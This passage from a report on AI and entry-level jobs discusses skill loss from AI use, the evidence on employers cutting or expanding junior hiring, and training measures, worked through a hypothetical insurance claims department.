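In the model, if the employee starts with full skill, the manager's choice raises output by about 24% at first. After three years, output is still about 5% higher than it would have been without AI. It falls below that level between four and five years after the choice and ends up about 6% lower. By then, the manager has probably left with a good record. If the employee goes back to working without AI, she recovers half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years.

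Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" for cases where the employee is worse off over her whole career than she would have been without AI. An employee who controls her own AI use and understands the consequences can't fall into it, because she could choose not to use AI. She may still accept lower output later in return for higher output now, so knowing about skill loss doesn't by itself lead people to prevent it.

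The danger can be greater for juniors when a tool works about equally well for everyone. Juniors then gain the most from it, use it most and may stop learning, while their experienced colleagues keep practising. In this version of the model, a junior who would become an expert under a manager planning for ten years may never do so under one planning for three.

All of this depends on the assumption that using AI always reduces learning. Some of the experiments on skill found the opposite when people asked AI for explanations, and Caosun and Aral say their results don't apply to such uses.

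Catrinescu extends the argument to whole companies. In every version of the model without apprenticeships, the savings a manager sees are more than ten times the later cost that the company can measure, after discounting both at the manager's rate. This helps explain why managers cut junior roles, and if the measured cost were the full cost, cutting would be a good decision for the company too. The case against cutting depends on losses that don't appear in the accounts, such as being slower to adapt when products or laws change.

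### When cutting junior roles makes sense

A company may no longer need the juniors it trains. In the break-even calculation before AI, training makes money if the junior has more than a 50% chance of staying. But if she has an 80% chance of staying and the company has only a 60% chance of still needing her, the chance of both is 48%, so training loses money. Waiting has some value when AI is changing quickly, because the company can hire later if demand is strong.

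Hiring experienced people may also be cheaper. If 60% of trained juniors stay, the company spends $50,000 on training for each one it keeps, or $75,000 after AI reduces the value of their early work. A company that can recruit an equally good person for an extra $40,000 saves money. Recruiting at that price is plausible in 2026, when many people with over ten years' experience are applying for entry-level jobs.

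The need for experts could also fall. Garicano (2025) sets out several possibilities in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*. If AI can work alone but only at a basic level, it replaces people in routine jobs and makes the best experts more valuable. If AI reaches expert level but still needs a person to work with it, everyone becomes about equally productive, so an expert adds little that a novice couldn't. If expert-level AI can work alone, people still work alongside it as long as computing power is too scarce for AI to do all the available work. If computing power becomes almost free and AI surpasses nearly everyone, AI does most tasks itself.

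Cutting junior roles makes sense for an employer only if it can still hire enough experienced people when it needs them, at a lower total cost than training its own, or if AI reduces its need for experienced people at least as fast as their number falls. The employer also has to count costs that arrive after its current managers have left, and allow for the years it would take to rebuild the supply of experienced workers if it is wrong.

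The first condition can't hold for every insurer at once, because they would all be competing for the same shrinking group of claims staff. People from other industries might fill some of the jobs, but they would have to learn how insurance claims work. Without many such recruits, the industry would avoid a shortage only if AI reduced its need for experienced staff quickly enough.

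## What employers can do, and what is known to work

An insurer that can't count on hiring trained claims staff from competitors, or on AI replacing them in time, has to train its own. Zywave's advice to reskill existing staff mainly addresses overstaffing. Preventing a shortage of managers takes other measures. The evidence for those measures ranges from randomised experiments to statements by companies that sell AI or recruitment services.

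### Reskilling existing staff

Reskilling can mean teaching an accountant to use an AI tool in her present job, which may take a few days, or preparing a data-entry clerk to handle claims, which may take years and a lot of a senior colleague's time. Training in the tool gives an employer more AI-capable workers, though it may also help them leave. Only training for a different job reduces overstaffing, because it moves people out of work that AI has taken over.

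The evidence for short AI courses is weak. Workday, which sells HR software, reports that employees who consistently gain from AI are twice as likely to receive substantial training as those who struggle with it. But employers may send their keenest users on courses, so the training may not have caused the gains. *AI is squeezing entry-level jobs, and future leaders with them* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey in which 73% of the employees who used AI most productively were managers or executives. Courses may therefore be missing the clerks whose tasks AI can most easily do, or the tools may suit managers' work better.

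The content of training matters too. An internal audit at Plus More, an accounting network, found that staff were using unregistered AI tools despite a policy against it. The network now teaches critical thinking and when not to trust AI output, alongside lessons in using Copilot, according to Human Resources Director's *AI adoption challenges HR leaders to rebuild the entry-level pipeline* (2026). This is the firm's own account, and it doesn't show whether staff catch more errors after the training.

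*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the longer kind of retraining, in which sanitation workers learned to operate sewer-cleaning robots. The paper presents its cases as illustrations, so the example shows that such a move is possible, but not how often it succeeds or what it costs.

### A minimum junior intake

An employer can protect its supply of managers by basing junior hiring on the vacancies for experienced staff it expects in a few years, not on this year's workload. The firms in Friebel and colleagues' model look only at workload, so they stop hiring and later have to hire in a rush. Keeping a minimum intake of juniors means paying and supervising people the employer could do without for now. The Air Force's missing captains and majors are good evidence of the danger, but they don't prove that a minimum intake would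 be worthwhile for an insurer.

In February 2026, IBM's chief HR officer, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company would triple its US entry-level hiring that year, including for software developers, according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026). She predicted that the most successful companies in three to five years would be those that had "doubled down on entry-level hiring" (Fortune, 2026).

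Constantz (2026) reported in *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era* that IBM declined to give hiring figures. Tripling could mean going from 200 hires to 600 or from 2,000 to 6,000, and it would be easier if the baseline were an unusually poor year for hiring.

In July, IBM's shares fell by about 25% after weak preliminary results. Days later, People Matters' *IBM CHRO announces 3x entry-level hiring after $70 billion market value loss* reported that the company was going ahead with the hiring plan. However, LaMoreaux's warning in the article that without junior hires "the well simply dries up" came from an event earlier in the year, so the article gives little evidence of whether IBM reconsidered the plan after the fall, or how many people it had hired by then.

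Many other US employers also planned to hire more graduates in 2026. *Outlook Brightens for College Class of 2026 Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), from the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), covers a survey of 185 employers in February and March. They expected to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026, whereas the comparable forecast from autumn 2025 was a fall of 2.4%. Employers with more than 5,000 staff expected an increase of 8.7%. Those hiring more mainly cited company growth and succession planning (preparing people to replace those who leave).

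NACE calls the 5.6% a median, but its *Job Outlook 2026 Spring Update* (2026) reports that 33.7% of employers planned to increase graduate hiring, 54.9% to maintain it and 11.4% to reduce it. The median employer is therefore maintaining its hiring, so either "maintaining" includes small increases or NACE calculated the median in some other way. The choice of average also matters. NACE's *Hiring Flat for the College Class of 2026* originally reported the autumn forecast as a mean, which gave a rise of 1.6%, whereas the median gave a fall. A safer summary is that employers planning increases outnumbered those planning cuts by about three to one. Only a fifth of eligible NACE members responded, and the figures cover all graduate jobs, including those that AI barely affects.

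A Korn Ferry report found that 81% of firms planned to increase early-career hiring over the next two years, according to Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026). The longer period may explain some of the difference from NACE's 33.7%, but Korn Ferry also sells recruitment services, so it gains when firms hire.

Other employers have cut back on hiring. In the Open University's survey of 1,500 UK business leaders in April and May 2026, 19% had reduced entry-level recruitment, and 42% of those linked the reduction to AI. That is about 8% of all the leaders, calculated from the figures in International Business Times' *AI Is Reshaping The Entry-Level Job Market* (2026). Over the previous year, 43% of the leaders had hired fewer staff of any kind.

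In BSI's newest survey, 49% of 1,287 leaders in nine countries said AI had already reduced entry-level opportunities, according to *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent* (Martins, 2026). That is far higher than the Open University's 8%, which counts leaders who had cut their own recruitment and connected the cut with AI. BSI's statement probably attracts more agreement because it is broader and names AI from the start.

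### Junior jobs built around checking and exceptions

When AI does the routine part of a junior job, an employer can keep the job by having the junior handle the cases AI gets wrong and the people it can't satisfy. This reduces overstaffing and gives juniors practice in judgment. At IBM, junior developers now spend less time coding and more time with clients, and junior HR staff step in when chatbots fail, according to Business Report's *IBM bets on young talent as AI reshapes the workforce*.

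Korn Ferry's report recommends that employers list the tasks in each junior job and decide which to automate, which to do with AI's help and which to protect because people learn from them. A junior recruiter who no longer schedules interviews, for example, would learn earlier how to advise hiring managers. About half of the report's respondents didn't know how their own entry-level roles would change.

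The exceptions that AI leaves for people may be too few to train many junior staff. IBM's HR assistant resolves about 94% of routine requests, according to People Matters. On a help desk with 1,000 requests a week, a similar system would leave about 60 for people. At half an hour each, those would take 30 hours a week, less than one full-time job. Catalyst, a London advertising agency, has one junior working across five client accounts that used to need several employees. That junior probably sees more variety than before, but the agency is training fewer people.

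Checking AI output is also hard for beginners. In a survey by IBM (2026), which sells AI systems and advice on using them, 71% of HR chiefs called the ability to supervise, validate and override AI the most essential skill for their workforce, but only 29% of employees ranked judgment as important. Juniors in Feng and colleagues' study repaired programs they barely understood, so juniors can approve an answer without being able to tell whether it is right. They need a senior to go through their decisions with them, at least at first.

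Some employers avoid this burden by hiring juniors who already have the judgment. Wilson reports that PwC found the junior roles most exposed to AI are seven times as likely as the least exposed to require senior skills such as leadership. *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the result as work that young people can't get. An employer that redesigns a junior job in this way may fill it well, but no longer uses it to train beginners.

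### Some hard work without AI

The best evidence on any of these measures comes from the experiments on AI and learning, in which hints and explanations generally did less harm than ready-made answers. These results support limiting ready-made answers more than banning AI. For example, a junior employee could assess a claim herself, write down her decision and reasons, and only then ask AI to criticise them.

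Suppose she does one assessment a week this way, and it takes four hours instead of two. Over 46 working weeks, the employer gives up 92 hours of her time, or $2,760 at $30 an hour. In return, it finds out what she can do without help, which her AI-assisted work may not show.

The employer still has to choose which work to protect. Sam Kidd, who runs the legal software company LawVu, doubts that lawyers learned much from years of gathering documents in a research room. He thinks they learned by being in the office and hearing how colleagues structured deals. If he is right, making juniors do old chores by hand would waste time they could spend sitting in on a difficult negotiation.

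Talogy, a consulting firm that sells talent management services, also recommends developing critical thinking from the start of a career. In its survey of 207 HR specialists, 78% were concerned that AI would cause a long-term loss of leadership skills. The survey didn't measure whether managers have become worse or whether Talogy's advice would help.

### Rewarding seniors who teach

When AI does the routine work that juniors used to do for senior staff, seniors with targets to meet have less reason to spend an afternoon explaining a claim to a junior. An employer can lower the seniors' targets, count teaching towards promotion or pay seniors for the time. Teaching one junior for two hours a week takes 92 hours over a 46-week working year, which costs $5,520 at $60 an hour.

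Emanuel and colleagues' study of young engineers supports the idea that the time seniors spend teaching juniors is valuable, but it doesn't test whether paying seniors makes them teach more or better. A bonus for each junior promoted could tempt seniors to recommend people who aren't ready, so paying for time spent teaching is probably safer.

IBM says it pays and rewards people "for skill development", according to *Workforce economics reshapes AI strategy* (Knight, 2026), which draws on an IBM interview series. Because this rewards employees for what they learn themselves, it may encourage a senior employee to take a course, but it gives her no reason to help anyone else.

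### Formal apprenticeships

An apprenticeship combines several of these measures. The employer commits to a set period of training, the apprentice accepts lower pay, and an outside exam tests what she has learned. The arrangement is meant to produce experienced staff for later years, and it makes dropping the training in a busy quarter harder for a manager.

In the German figures from 1991, large firms lost money during training even on assumptions that gave small firms a profit. The figures are cost estimates and don't compare trained apprentices with similar people who didn't get a place. They also predate today's AI, which could reduce the value of an apprentice's early work much more in an office than in a bakery.

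The exam also makes the apprentice easier to poach, and a large firm that loses money during training needs her to stay afterwards. An industry could share the cost of training through a levy on all employers, so that firms that poach also pay.

### A claims department of 40 people

In a hypothetical example with assumed figures, an insurance claims department has 8 clerks, 10 junior handlers, 16 experienced handlers and 6 managers, and the number of claims is fixed. The department's head starts by listing tasks rather than job titles.

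| Task | Hours a week now | Hours with AI, including checking | How the work is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claims and sorting documents | 320 | 200 | AI does it, clerks correct it |
| Letters and file notes | 280 | 240 | AI drafts, handlers correct |
| Ordinary claims | 400 | 400 | Juniors decide some before consulting AI |
| Disputed and unusual claims | 320 | 320 | Experienced handlers, sometimes with a junior |
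| Supervising, teaching and meetings | 280 | 280 | Managers and experienced handlers |
| Total | 1,600 | 1,440 | |

The 160 hours saved equal four full-time jobs in theory. Data entry accounts for 120 of those hours, and clerks do all of it, so the saving there amounts to three clerks' work. The other 40 hours are spread over 32 people, at an hour and a quarter each. The department can't easily cut a job to capture those 40 hours, but it could use them for teaching.

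A department head should also allow for changes in the price of AI. Ravindran and colleagues cite a Gartner forecast that by 2030 generative AI will cost over $3 per customer query resolved, which would be more than many offshore workers cost. A department that had dismissed its clerks by then would have to pay the higher price or hire again.

Next, the head asks how long a newcomer would need to learn each person's job, and who could do it in the meantime. One handler may be the only person who understands flood claims. A clerk may have set up the checks on the AI system, so her job looks unnecessary even though she is the kind of AI-capable worker Zywave warns about losing. Finding this out before making any cuts is cheaper than reversing them, as Ford did when it rehired hundreds of engineers to fix quality problems.

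The number of juniors an employer needs to hire depends on how many vacancies it expects among experienced staff. Suppose that every two years three experienced handlers leave and a fourth moves up to replace a departing manager. The department then needs two newly trained handlers a year. Training takes three years and 20% of juniors leave each year, so 51% of them finish (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The department therefore has to hire about four juniors a year. It would need about two if there were one vacancy a year, and about six if there were three.

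The current job market is a poor guide to that number. The US lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, which could dampen expectations of a "turnover wave" in 2027, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). Insurance employment had fallen for 13 months in a row. Few people may therefore leave the department in 2027, but juniors hired that year will fill vacancies in 2030.

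### One budget for clerks and juniors

Suppose the department has $220,000 a year for training and spends $40,000 of it on AI courses. Retraining a clerk as a handler costs $20,000, which is less than training a junior because the clerk already knows the company's systems. As in the earlier break-even example, AI has raised the net cost of training a junior from $30,000 to $45,000. Before that increase, the budget was just enough for the courses, three clerks and four juniors. The same plan now costs $280,000.

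The table compares the options for the first year, assuming that clerks also need three years to become handlers but that only 10% leave each year.

| Plan | Cost, including courses | Handlers ready in three years (two needed) | Clerks without enough work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 juniors | $220,000 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 4 juniors and 3 clerks | $280,000 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 1 junior and 3 clerks | $145,000 | 2.7 | 0 |
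| 3 clerks | $100,000 | 2.2 | 0 |

Hiring four juniors fits the budget, but if the clerks earn $50,000 each, the department also spends $150,000 a year on people without enough to do. Retraining the clerks and hiring nobody looks best on paper, because it costs less than half as much and should still fill both vacancies.

But the department can do this only once. In the second year there are no spare clerks left to retrain, and it needs four juniors again, at a total cost of $220,000. The head would have to ask for more than twice what the department had just spent, before any shortage had appeared. If the request is refused, the shortage appears three years later.

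Retraining three clerks and hiring one junior is probably the better plan. Even if one clerk gives up at the start, the department can expect about two new handlers. It also has $75,000 left to pay for teaching and for juniors to work without AI. Its 37 people are one more than the work requires, which keeps the 40 spare hours a week for teaching.

Each quarter, the head could then check:

- the hours AI saves, after subtracting time spent checking and redoing its work
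- the share of deliberately planted errors that juniors find in AI output
- the hours that experienced staff spend teaching
- departures of experienced and AI-capable staff over the past 12 months
- the number of trainees in their first, second and third years

A single quarter's departures mean little in a department this small. With an average of two departures a year among managers and experienced handlers, two or more will leave in the same quarter about once every three years by chance.

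The number of trainees in each year is the earliest warning sign. Under the assumptions above, if four trainees start, about three remain in the second year and two or three in the third. If the department has only one first-year trainee and no clerks in retraining, it can expect to be one or two handlers short three years later, even if every other figure on the list looks good.
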